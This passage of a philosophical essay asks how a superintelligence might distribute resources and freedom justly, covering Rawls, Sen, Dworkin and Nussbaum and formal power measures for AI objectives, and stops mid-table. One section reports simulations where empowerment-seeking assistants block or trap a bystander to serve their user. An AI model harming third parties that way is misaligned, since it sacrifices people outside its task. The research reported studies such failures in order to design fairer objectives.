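Children pose a problem for Nozick's framework even when there is plenty of land. Dina, an invented example, is 17 and grew up in a farming settlement whose founders wanted no contact with outsiders. The law lets her leave at 18, and the superintelligence would then pay her an income. But she has never met anyone from elsewhere, her teachers have told her that outsiders starve, and her parents would never speak to her again if she left. She didn't choose the settlement, and her right to leave is only formal.

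Nozick thought that children must somehow learn what else the world offers, but recognised that a strict community may want to keep this from them. Rawls took a firmer position, because he regarded children as future citizens with claims of their own. He wrote that if the private sphere is supposed to be a space exempt from justice, "there is no such thing". In *Political Liberalism*, he asked that children in withdrawn religious groups learn their civil rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, so that they do not remain members because they are unaware of those rights.

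A superintelligence could make it easier for Dina to use her right to leave without advising her to do so. It could require every school to teach children their rights and how people live elsewhere, and offer every 18-year-old a paid year away with a right to return. These rules are general, stable and easy to understand, and they don't depend on any forecast about Dina. The system should judge its success by what young people know and can afford, not by how many leave, because aiming for a certain number of departures would mean steering how people live.

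People in the settlement could object that such rules would destroy it. They may be right, and something of value would then be lost. But if children stay only because they know of nothing else, their staying isn't evidence that they consent. The system also couldn't remove every hardship of leaving. Even if it stopped the elders from ordering families to shun Dina, it couldn't make her mother write to her.

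The case becomes harder if the community also has powerful AI. Ramsahoye classifies possible futures by how well communities pass on their cultures and how easily people and ideas can cross their borders. Strong cultures with closed borders produce what Ramsahoye calls "meta-dystopian enclosure". A community might use AI to screen every message from outside, or even to design members whose values suit it, so that they never wish to leave and the freedom to do so would not help them.

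All parents shape what their children want, so a workable rule would restrict the methods communities use rather than forbid the influence itself. It would forbid adults to deceive children about the outside world or to engineer them to be content. Some communities would consider even this an attack on their way of life, and its effects would certainly not be neutral.

### Whether just institutions are enough

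The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice also depends on what people choose to do within the rules. A surgeon might be willing to work for $100,000 but refuse to operate for less than $300,000. The difference principle allows the higher salary if patients, including the poorest, would be worse off without her. But the salary is necessary only because she insists on it. Cohen argued that if she really accepted the principle, she would work for less, though he allowed her to give reasonable weight to her own interests.

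He also argued that Rawls could not consistently define what belongs to the basic structure. If institutions belong because of their profound effects, then customs and attitudes should belong too. Rawls could exclude them by counting only institutions backed by force, but then profound effects could not be the reason for the choice. Rawls admitted that the concept was "somewhat vague" and that it was not always clear which institutions to include.

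Defenders of Rawls have replied that justice needs public rules, and that nobody can check what pay a surgeon would have accepted. A superintelligence might know that figure, so this reply would no longer be enough. A better reply is that people who had to justify every career decision by its effect on the worst off would have little room for ends of their own. Cohen wanted people to share an ethos that would lead surgeons to work for less without being forced. If he is right, people in a society with just institutions could still make unjust choices, but it does not follow that a superintelligence should correct them. The surgeon example would also matter less if machines performed the operations.

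Susan Moller Okin raised a related objection, that Rawls had said little about justice inside the family. Women do most of the unpaid work of raising children, which leaves many of them poorer and more vulnerable after a divorce, and children first learn about justice at home. Okin thought Rawls's own theory could be used to criticize this division of work, since the imagined parties who choose the principles do not know whether they will be men or women.

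Rawls answered that his principles do not govern a family's inner life directly, but do limit it, because its members are equal citizens first. He mentioned a common proposal that raising children should entitle a wife to half of what her husband earns during the marriage and, if they divorce, half of the increase in the family's assets. He said he would like to think Okin was right, but that psychology and social theory would have to settle whether just rules were enough to cure the faults of the family. A superintelligence could apply the proposed rule without knowing how a couple divides the work at home. If women still did most of that work, Rawls's approach would support compensating them further or helping to equalise the shares, for instance with free childcare, but not regularly reminding husbands to do more.

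Liam Murphy questioned whether institutions and people should be held to separate standards. He argued that if the aim of justice is to improve the lives of the worst off, both should pursue that aim, and institutions are simply one means to it. A rich person in an unjust country might do more good by giving money directly to the poor than by campaigning for better laws, and it would be strange if justice required her to campaign. Rawls held that the right principle for something depends on what kind of thing it is. Institutions need clear public rules that last for generations, while people have families, friends and projects.

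Murphy's challenge is harder to dismiss for a superintelligence, which has no family to look after and could often see that a direct intervention would help a poor person more than any general rule. If its only aim were to benefit the worst off, it would have no principled reason to stop at institutions. The reason has to come from the people it serves, who need to be able to plan and who disagree about what would count as helping them. This reason is strongest for choices about how to live and much weaker for food or medicine, which nearly everyone wants. Murphy's argument is therefore a good one for direct emergency aid where the rules have failed someone, but a weaker one for guidance.

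### Who counts as a member

These arrangements are for members of society, and Rawls simplified who counts as a member. He imagined a closed society that people enter only by birth and leave only by death, and he set aside people whose disabilities were too severe for them ever to take part in social cooperation. A superintelligence that administered institutions for everyone would have to include them. It might also join all countries into a single basic structure, in which case "the least advantaged" would mean the poorest people in the world rather than the poorest in a rich country.

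Rawls based full membership in society on two moral powers. These are a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the capacity for a conception of the good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could in principle have both powers without being sentient. It would then be a person in Rawls's political sense, with its own claims on society.

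Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to AI systems that would count as persons under Rawls's conception. Society could add sentience to the requirements, but citizenship would then depend on a disputed doctrine about the mind. It could give up Rawls's conception of the person, but it would lose his way of handling deep disagreement. It could give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, although the two would differ in what makes them the same person over time, how they continue to exist and why they cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the fourth response, which is to accept these systems as persons and rethink what natural and artificial persons would owe one another.

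They do not believe that current AI systems have the two powers, and they expect that developers would have to build these in deliberately, along with lasting memory and stable commitments. The designer of a superintelligence could therefore choose which powers to include. A system that maintains fair institutions needs something like a sense of justice, but it doesn't need a conception of the good to revise and pursue for itself. Without one, it would not be a citizen by Rawls's test, and it would have no share of its own to defend when it set the rules for everyone else's shares. If it were sentient, people might still owe it decent treatment.

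Other developers might build AIs with both powers anyway. The system would then have to apply rules about votes and incomes written for citizens who are born one at a time to a citizen that could make a thousand copies of itself overnight.

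## Choosing what to distribute

Whoever sets the rules about incomes has to decide whether income is the right thing to share out. Ana and her neighbour can have the same income and very different lives. A superintelligence might be able to measure how happy people are and share out happiness instead.

Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) describes problems with distributing resources according to how happy they make people. Sen imagined a disabled man who gets half as much pleasure from any income as someone who is very easily pleased. A government that wanted to maximize total happiness would give the disabled man less money, because he would get less pleasure from it. A government that wanted everyone equally happy would give him more, but only if he was miserable. If he had a sunny temperament, he would get no help with his disability. The same government would have to supply champagne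 and caviar to people who couldn't be content with beer and a sandwich.

The three best-known alternatives measure something other than people's feelings. They are Rawls's primary goods, Ronald Dworkin's resources and Sen's own capabilities. (Ronald Dworkin was a legal philosopher, and a different person from the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism.)

### Primary goods

Primary goods are all-purpose means that people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Rawls listed five kinds:

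1. Basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience.
2. Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a variety of opportunities to choose from.
3. The powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility.
4. Income and wealth.
5. The social bases of self-respect, meaning features of institutions, such as equal rights that everyone publicly recognises, that help people feel their lives are worth something.

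Rawls based his list on what free and equal citizens need in order to cooperate fairly with others and to form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. He deliberately didn't survey the religions and philosophies in a society and average what their followers need. The resulting list doesn't rank a shopkeeper's life above or below a monk's. Rawls claimed only that it was fair to citizens, not that it struck a fair balance between their doctrines, so Ben can't complain merely because income is more useful to the shopkeeper.

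Everything on Rawls's list is also publicly observable. A government can check whether women have the same legal rights as men but can't easily check whether they feel worthy of respect, so Rawls included the social bases of self-respect rather than the feeling itself.

Comparing people by five kinds of goods requires weighting the goods. A clerk may have a good salary and no say over his work, while the organiser of a small cooperative has authority and little money. Rawls reduced the problem by giving priority to liberties and fair opportunity, and in the simplest version of his theory he identified the least advantaged by income and wealth alone. This is easy to apply, but the clerk will never count as badly off. A superintelligence could calculate any index instantly, but it couldn't look up the right weights, because people who care more about authority than money would choose different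 ones. Citizens could vote on the weights, which would at least make them public.

### The surfer at Malibu

Rawls's original list left out free time. The economist Richard Musgrave pointed out that someone who worked 20 hours a week would then count as no better off than someone who worked 60 hours for the same pay. A person who could earn a good living but preferred to surf would count among the least advantaged and have a claim to support from everyone else.

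In *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988), Rawls answered that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves". He suggested adding leisure to the primary goods. If the standard working day is 8 hours, a worker has 16 hours of leisure and the surfer has 24. Rawls valued the surfer's 8 extra hours the same as everything the poorest full-time workers get, so society would owe the surfer no income. He said this holds only if society makes sure there is fruitful work for people to do.

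In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, Philippe Van Parijs (1991) made a liberal case for paying everyone a basic income, whether or not they work. He imagined two people, Crazy and Lazy, with equal claims to land that neither made. Crazy wants to farm more than an equal share, and Lazy hardly wants to farm at all. If Crazy uses Lazy's land, Crazy should pay rent, and Lazy can live on it without exploiting anybody. Van Parijs argued that jobs are partly like land. When good jobs are scarce, the people who hold them have something others want, and a tax on that advantage could fund the basic income. Critics replied that surfers on a basic income still live off other people's work and give nothing back.

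That objection depends on somebody having to work. If machines did nearly everything, the standard working day could shrink to nothing, and the surfer would have no more leisure than anyone else. Rawls's rule would then give him a full share, but Rawls's condition would become hard to meet. A superintelligence could create jobs for everyone, but it is doubtful whether work is fruitful when a machine would do it better in a second. So the case for an unconditional income is much stronger in such a world than it was in 1991.

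### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin imagined castaways on an uninhabited island who want to divide it equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer splits the island's goods into lots and adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test. Nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own, because they could have bought that bundle with their own shells.

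Ben might spend all his shells on one quiet cove. He would own less than the others, but he wouldn't swap his share for any of theirs. The auctioneer never has to judge whether quiet is worth wanting. If the others wanted the cove too, Ben would have to pay more for it, and Dworkin thought this was right because the price reflects how much they give up by letting him have it.

After the auction, people's fortunes begin to differ. Dworkin wanted to leave in place differences caused by people's choices, including deliberate gambles, and to compensate people for bad luck they didn't choose. He treated an unwanted craving as a kind of handicap. Carla would therefore bear her own losses if she simply liked betting, but she might have a claim to help with a compulsion that she rejects every morning.

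Giving everyone the same number of shells would not help Ana much, because she would spend many of hers on equipment that the others don't need. Dworkin considered auctioning people's abilities along with the land, but rejected the idea because it would lead to what he called the slavery of the talented. The castaways would bid for the best farmer's harvests, and he would have to spend most of his shells buying back his own time.

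Ordinary insurance can't help Ana either. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains that a policy against blindness for someone born blind would cost more than her care. Dworkin therefore asked what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk without knowing who would be unlucky. The state would collect the premiums as taxes and pay out to those who have the condition. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* questions whether this would end the envy, because someone who can't work might get a generous payment and still miss the company and sense of purpose that others get from their jobs.

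A superintelligence would make this imaginary insurance more important, because real insurance depends on not knowing who will need it. If insurers could foresee everyone's illnesses, they would charge each customer roughly what her treatment would cost.

### Sen's capabilities

Sen thought Rawls made a fetish of goods because Rawls measured how well off someone is by the goods she has rather than by what those goods do for her. Sen's standard was "basic capability", a person's ability to do certain things, such as move about, eat enough, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

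A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning if they choose to. Ratti and Graves (2025) illustrate the difference with a standard example in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. A woman who is fasting and a woman who is starving are both short of food, so they have the same functioning. But the fasting woman has a capability the starving woman lacks, because she could eat if she chose to, and most people would say that only the starving woman needs help.

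Whether people can turn resources into functionings depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls conversion factors. These can be personal, such as strength or the ability to read; social, such as a custom that keeps girls out of school; or environmental, such as the climate. A bicycle is very useful to a healthy person in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but nearly useless in a desert. Ana's mobility depends on her body, on how other people treat wheelchair users, and on how many buildings have steps.

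Rawls had warned that hard cases can distract people's moral judgment by arousing pity. Sen answered that leaving such cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that differences in conversion also arise outside hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and body size, which affects how much food and cloth they need.

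### Dividing 200 units

Suppose a superintelligence has 200 units of resources to divide between Ana and Ben, and considers only their mobility, or how freely they can get about. Ana gains 0.5 units of mobility from each unit of resources, and Ben gains 1.

Equal shares give each of them 100 units, so Ana has a mobility of 50 and Ben has 100. For equal capability, Ana needs x units such that 0.5x = 200 − x. Her share is then about 133 units and Ben's about 67, and each has a mobility of about 67. The table also shows the results when there is ten times as much to divide.

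| Total units | Rule | Ana's units | Ana's mobility | Ben's units | Ben's mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Equal shares | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | Equal capability | 133 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 2,000 | Equal shares | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | Equal capability | 1,333 | 667 | 667 | 667 |

Focusing on capabilities doesn't settle how to distribute them. Sen pointed out that we could equalise them, put the worst-off person first or maximise the total. Maximising total mobility would give all 200 units to Ben because he uses them most efficiently, which is the same kind of result Sen disliked about maximising happiness.

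Strict equality is also a problem, because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. If Ana turned each unit into only 0.01 of mobility, equality would require giving her 198 of the 200 units, and she and Ben would both end up with a mobility of about 2. Sen made the same criticism of rules based only on who is worst off.

Dworkin's insurance handles such extreme cases better. Suppose Ana and Ben each had 100 units and an even chance of being the one who uses a wheelchair and gets mobility from resources at Ana's actual rate of 0.5 per unit. A buyer who wanted the same mobility either way would agree to pay about 33 units if she could walk and receive about 33 if she couldn't, which produces the equal-capability division. A buyer who cared only about her average mobility would buy no insurance. Most people would probably fall somewhere in between. But at a rate of 0.01, hardly anyone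 would agree to give up nearly everything in the lucky case for a mobility of 2 in the unlucky one. The insurance therefore keeps the transfer within sensible limits, but only by leaving some people with very little mobility.

The calculation so far treats Ana's rate as fixed, but steps and kerbs are part of the reason it is low. If ramps cost 30 units and raised her rate to 0.8, an equal-capability division of the remaining 170 units would give her and Ben about 76 each. Both would be better off than under the equal-capability division without ramps, because Ben would have to give up less to make up for Ana's difficulties. A designer who considers conversion factors has reason to look for improvements like this, which a comparison of incomes would miss. A rule that new buildings must have ramps also meets the four criteria for a background condition.

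### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed Sen's idea into a list of ten central capabilities. In brief, they are:

1. Life of a normal length.
2. Bodily health.
3. Bodily integrity, including safety from assault.
4. Senses, imagination and thought.
5. Emotions, including attachments to other people.
6. Practical reason, which means being able to form and reflect on a plan of life.
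7. Affiliation, which means living with others and being treated with dignity.
8. Living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political and material.

Nussbaum wanted constitutions to guarantee everyone all ten capabilities up to a threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*. A government can't make up for a lack of bodily safety by providing more play. Ratti and Graves note that it is unclear where the thresholds lie, so a superintelligence told only to secure the ten capabilities would still have to determine how much of each is enough.

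Sen refused to fix a list of this kind. He had argued in 1979 that the weights of different capabilities depend on the society. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he asked whether a theory that uses capabilities needs a complete list of them. He didn't object to making lists for particular purposes, since a study of child hunger needs a different list from a study of political freedom. But he didn't want theorists to fix a permanent list without public discussion.

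The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports two further criticisms. Alison Jaggar objected that Nussbaum paid too little attention to unequal power, and Bernard Williams questioned what counts as a capability. A new brand of washing powder gives shoppers another choice, but it would be odd to say that it gives them a new capability. A superintelligence could add trivial options like this without limit and count them as success, so it needs some list of capabilities that matter. Jaggar's concern about power then applies to who writes the list. If a few people at one company did, their view of what matters in life could shape institutions everywhere.

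A reasonable compromise is to start with a short list of basic capabilities and let each society add to it and set the weights. Nobody is likely to object to including food, shelter and movement. People could change the rest as their views changed, but the system could not add anything on its own.

### How abundance changes the dispute

With 200 units, no division can give both Ana and Ben a mobility of 150. Ana would need 300 units and Ben 150, so the minimum total is 450. If everyone gets an equal share, the total has to reach 600 before Ana gets her 300. Between 450 and 600 units, the choice between equal shares and a threshold of capability matters a great deal, because there is enough to bring both of them to the threshold but equal shares leave Ana below it. Above 600, equal shares take both of them past the threshold. With 2,000 units divided equally, Ana has a mobility of 500, more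 than three times the threshold.

Abundance therefore settles most of this dispute for anyone who thinks that people should have enough. It does not for someone who wants strict equality, since the gap in mobility under equal shares grows from 50 to 500. But if a full life requires only 150, a gap between 500 and 1,000 seems much less serious than one between 50 and 100. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel calls the aim of giving people enough of certain goods "satisficing", in contrast to maximising. A system with this aim can stop once everyone has enough, whereas a system that maximised mobility would always have a reason to interfere further.

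But abundance would not get everyone past the threshold. A person with a rate of 0.01 would need 15,000 units to reach 150, and for some conditions no amount of resources is enough until somebody discovers a treatment.

The threshold may also rise as people get richer. Sen often cited Adam Smith's point that a country's wealth and customs affect which goods count as necessities. Smith's example was the linen shirt. The Greeks and Romans had lived without linen, but a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. If taking part in ordinary life required ten times as much once everyone had ten times as much, Ana and Ben would be no closer to the threshold with 2,000 units than with 200. Such a rise is unlikely for food and medicine, but quite possible for clothes, weddings and holidays.

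### Objections from Rawls and Pogge

Rawls replied to Sen that the list of primary goods already reflects the most important capabilities. The list depends on what goods do for citizens, because it consists of what they need to develop and use their two moral powers. Rawls saw no need to measure differences in ability above the minimum required to take a full part in society. People with more talent for judging, for example, will more often become judges, and he thought a fair system of education and hiring was enough to make that just.

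Rawls relied on the flexibility of his list of primary goods to deal with cases where illness or accident takes someone below the minimum. Income and wealth include public services as well as money, so medical care can be part of a person's share. Legislators, who know how common each illness is and what it costs to treat, can decide how much care to guarantee. The shares are also what people can expect over a whole life, so two people can have the same share at birth even if one later needs ten operations and the other needs none.

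This is a good answer for someone with a broken leg, and it comes close to Dworkin's insurance. It probably works for Ana too. Her need is permanent, but ramps and a wheelchair would let her take a full part in society. It doesn't cover the people with very severe disabilities whom Rawls set aside. He thought everyone plainly had duties to them, but he did not know whether he could work out from his theory how strong those duties were. He allowed that Sen's approach might be needed to supplement it.

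Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, defended resources on different grounds. He argued that compensating people for having fewer capabilities requires a society to judge their natural endowments worse than other people's, which is insulting. Under a standard based on resources, a society can regard bodies as merely different, as it regards eye colours. On this view, Ana's complaint is that architects designed buildings for other people's bodies, not that something is wrong with hers. Pogge also argued that the capability approach had not produced a public standard of justice that specified how much a society owed to whom.

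Pogge's first argument is a strong reason to build ramps and to be careful about how officials explain grants. It is weaker for needs that don't come from how buildings are designed, such as chronic pain, where it seems evasive to say that bodies merely differ. The capability approach can also compare Ana's and Ben's mobility without ranking them as people. A system comes closer to insulting people if it tries to work out who is worse off overall by weighing one person's mobility against another's eyesight, intelligence and charm. A superintelligence could attempt that, but Pogge's argument is a good reason not to.

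Another objection is that any list of capabilities ranks ways of life. Ratti and Graves note that nobody would want a society to foster the capability to become a hitman, so somebody has to choose which capabilities matter, and that choice expresses a view about how to live. A common defence is that the list guarantees opportunities and leaves people free to ignore them. Ben is free to fast and never play a game or vote. But resources spent on stadiums can't be spent on quiet places, so he may lose something even if nobody makes him watch football. The objection is weakest for things useful in almost any life and gets stronger as a list grows to include play and imagination. Nussbaum denied that her list was perfectionist, and whether she was right is a question about neutrality.

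### What the system would need to know

Rawls believed that nobody could measure the full range of people's capabilities in practice, and perhaps not even in theory. A superintelligence might well be able to measure much of that range. The table shows what it would need to find out about Ana under each standard.

| Standard | What the system must know | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Primary goods | Her legal rights, opportunities, income, wealth and perhaps working hours | Her body, except for medical care, and her aims |
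| Resources | What she bids for, whether she has an insured condition, and what cover people would have bought | Why she wants the things she bids for |
| Capabilities | Her means, her body and skills, her surroundings, and everything these would allow her to do | In principle, which of her opportunities she takes |

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set out the requirements for capabilities in a formal model. A person's functionings b depend on her resources x, her personal characteristics c, the conditions of her society s, and the way she uses what she has, which they write as a function f. In their notation, b = f(x; s, c). Her freedom is the set of all the functionings she could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. So the system has to work out the lives that Ana could have had, as well as the one she has. (How to put a number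 on such a set is a separate problem.)

This information makes the standard both workable and intrusive. Fasting and starving can look the same from outside, and the system can tell them apart only if it knows whether the woman could have eaten if she had wanted to. Deciding whether Carla could have stopped betting last night would be even harder, because the answer depends partly on her state of mind. A system that knew this about everyone would know enough to manage their lives. London and Heidari present their model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say it is not currently meant for automating compliance. They also use it to describe how help can turn into unjustified paternalism or domination.

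Some ways of promoting capabilities require much less information. A city without steps helps Ana even if nobody knows she exists. Thresholds are less intrusive than strict equality because they require identifying only the people who fall below them, and abundance reduces the information needed further. If everyone has 1,000 units and the mobility threshold is 150, anyone who gets at least 0.15 of mobility from each unit will reach it. Only people with a lower rate would need extra help, and they could apply for it. With 100 units each, the rate would have to be at least 1.5, so both Ana and Ben would have to apply.

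A designer could therefore give everyone an equal income, make public places accessible, and let people claim more if they have a condition that keeps them below a threshold. Only people who made a claim would have to disclose anything. The extra help should depend on the condition, not on how mobile the person has become. Otherwise, any effort Ana made to get about would reduce her grant, as with the $250. But proud people, and people who don't know what they are missing, would not apply. The system could publish clear information about what is available, but looking for those people one by one would bring back the surveillance.

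### What would still be scarce

Machines could produce any number of wheelchairs, but they couldn't give everyone a high rank, because only one person in ten can be in the top tenth of anything. Doubling everyone's income wouldn't change anyone's rank. Rawls's approach to status is to give people equal public standing, which everyone can have at once. Having many choirs, chess clubs and other groups in a society also helps, because someone with little status in one may be admired in another.

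Human attention is limited in a similar way. Every hour someone spends listening to you is an hour of their life, so people can't on average receive more human attention than they give. Eight billion people could not all have a million regular listeners. AI could provide endless artificial listeners, but they would not satisfy a poet who wants other people to read her.

The company of particular people is even harder to distribute. A superintelligence could support affiliation, which is on Nussbaum's list, by providing free time, meeting places and transport. This would secure the opportunity to make friends, but nobody has a right to any particular friend. Giving everyone a fair share of a popular woman's evenings would mean treating her time as common property, which would be another version of the slavery of the talented.

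Particular places are easier to divide, and Dworkin's auction suits them well. If all the castaways had ten times as many shells, the price of the quiet cove would rise about tenfold and one person would still get it. Who gets such goods depends on how much each bidder has compared with the others, so bringing everyone up to a threshold is not enough. Ben could have everything he needs and still lose every quiet valley on Earth to people a hundred times richer. Along with political influence, this is a reason to limit large fortunes. For places that nobody should own, the system could use a lottery or let people take turns.

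The surfer at Malibu would face this kind of scarcity too. He would no longer have trouble supporting himself, but a wave usually has room for only one rider, and many more people would have the whole day free to surf. Surfers already argue over whether locals, the best riders, or those who have surfed a spot the longest should go first.

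## Measuring people's freedom as an objective

A designer who wants the system to expand what people can do may want to measure this as a number, so that the system can compare how free two policies leave people. Economists have long looked for ways to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and AI researchers have more recently written formulas that a machine could maximise. Even failed attempts are useful, because anyone who writes such a formula has to decide how much each option counts.

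### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms, or conditions that a ranking should meet. In plain terms, they are:

1. Two sets with one option each give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options together give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, doesn't change which set gives more freedom.

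Each axiom seems harmless, but the only ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive.

The axioms imply that a choice between two careers, nursing and painting, gives exactly as much freedom as a choice between two washing powders, A and B. By the first axiom, nursing alone gives as much freedom as powder A alone. By the third axiom, this equality holds when painting is added to both, so nursing and painting together give as much freedom as powder A and painting. The first axiom also implies that painting alone gives as much freedom as powder B alone, and adding powder A to both shows that powder A and painting give as much freedom as the two powders. Similar steps show that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom, and the second axiom ensures that a larger set always gives more.

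Sen objected that three dreadful options would then give as much freedom as three excellent ones. The philosopher Charles Taylor had made a similar point about counting restrictions in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). Communist Albania had banned religion but had few traffic lights, while Londoners could worship freely but had to stop at red lights many times a day. Albania might have been the freer country by a simple count of the acts prevented.

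Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, attributed the problem to the first axiom. He weakened the second, so that an extra option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, and weakened the third similarly. The remaining rankings all count options only up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of ten, ten washing powders would give a person as much freedom as anyone could have. Foster thought counting was reasonable if people knew only how many options there were. But people usually know more than that, and a superintelligence would know much more.

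### Control over the future

Computer scientists have a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It treats a person's actions as signals and the future state of the world as the message received. Her empowerment is the channel capacity between the two, which is the most information, in bits, that her actions could carry about that future state. If she can reliably bring about any of eight different states, her empowerment is 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the same thing happens whatever she does, it is 0. An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what she wants, so the measure appeals to those who want a system to provide means and let people choose their own goals.

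Empowering one person can disempower another, however. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's control over future states, measured by a variant of empowerment based on how the user actually behaves. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do, the bystander ended up with less control than if the assistant had acted at random. In one layout, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him would not have helped the user.

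Assistants that tried to infer and serve the user's goal did no better. When they could also freeze the bystander, they disempowered him in 96% of layouts. Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where he had lost out, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and noted that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. A system that serves billions of people needs some rule for weighting them.

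### From one goal to one person's power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham work out such a rule in detail in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They derive much of their formula from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu did, and choose the rest for simplicity or for the incentives it gives the system. They build the formula in stages, starting with a single goal.

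A goal is any set of states of the world someone might want, such as all the states in which the nurse is a painter. Her capability to attain a goal, C, is the probability that she would attain it if she had it, reduced a little for each step of delay. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if she reaches the end without attaining it. Otherwise, C is the average of its possible values one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ_h slightly below 1. If γ_h is 0.99, a goal that she is certain to attain in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The system needs a model of how she would act if she had each goal, including her mistakes, but it doesn't need to know which goals she has.

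Her individual power, I, combines all her possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The symbol Σ means that the system adds up C^ζ over all goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability, so one goal she is certain to attain counts for more than two she has even odds of attaining. The logarithm converts the total into bits, so each extra bit means twice as many goals. If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k.

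Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. The table shows what this implies if we ignore discounting and count only the goals listed.

| Situation | Sum of squared probabilities | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose either of two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| She can choose any of eight certain outcomes | 8 | 3 bits |
| She can choose either of two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |
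| One of four outcomes happens at random, whatever she does | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 bits |

The coin-toss case comes from an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). A passenger can choose between two buses, each of which goes to one of two different villages depending on a coin toss. She can aim for any of the four villages, but she will reach it only half the time. By this measure, she has no more power than someone whose only bus always goes to the same place. One argument for a ζ of 2 is that it makes the scale symmetrical. With four possible outcomes, a person who fully controls which one occurs has 2 bits of power, and a person whose outcome is completely random has −2.

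### Adding up people and times

The next stage combines individuals into the present power of the whole population, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The system adds up one term for each person. The exponent ξ (xi) sets how much priority the least powerful get. If ξ is 1, someone with two certain options adds ½ to the sum, and someone with 16 adds 1/16. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum means more power. People with many options add almost nothing, so the system gains little by giving them more.

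Suppose two people have two options each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the system takes one option away from the first person, that person's term alone rises to 1. The sum then exceeds 1 however many options the second person gets, so no gain to the second person can offset that loss. But with three people who have two options each, the sum starts at 1.5. If the system leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two 16 each, the sum falls to 1.125, so the system would make the trade.

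Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people can justify taking away one person's last bit. A ξ of 2 protects her against the gains of three others, but protecting her against the gains of eight billion would take a ξ of about 33.

Such a high value has absurd consequences. Suppose one person has two options and everyone else has millions. With a ξ of 33, the system would cut eight billion people down to four options each if that raised the one person from two options to four. Strict equality of mobility has the same problem. A low ξ avoids it but lets the system sacrifice one person for a small crowd. The idea of freedom doesn't determine the value of ξ, so whoever sets it is making a judgment about fairness.

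The final measure, L, covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum now runs over every moment u from the present, t, onwards. The discount factor γ_r makes later moments count for less, and the exponent η (eta) penalises power that rises and falls over time. With ξ and η both 1 and no discounting, the sum for a person who has 2 bits at each of two moments is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If she had 1 bit and then 3, it would be ½ + ⅛ = 0.625, which is worse although the total in bits is the same. E is the average over possible futures, and ρ (rho) sets how strongly the system avoids uncertainty.

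The system then tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L. A last parameter, β_r, sets how strongly it favours the best-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and a system that maximised it without restraint might drive those aspects to extremes.

They tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square he wanted to reach. The robot did not know his goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is very close to providing a background condition and leaving the rest to him, though a test with only one person and one door is an easy case.

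### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about their system's behaviour in toy models, including one about how many options to offer a person. Suppose each option leads to a different outcome, and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. Her reliability is β_h, meaning that she is e^β_h times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other. The best number of options is then about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), whereas an empowerment-maximising system would offer as many as it could.

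With a β_h of 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other. If ζ is 2, the formula gives a menu of 19 options.

| Options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
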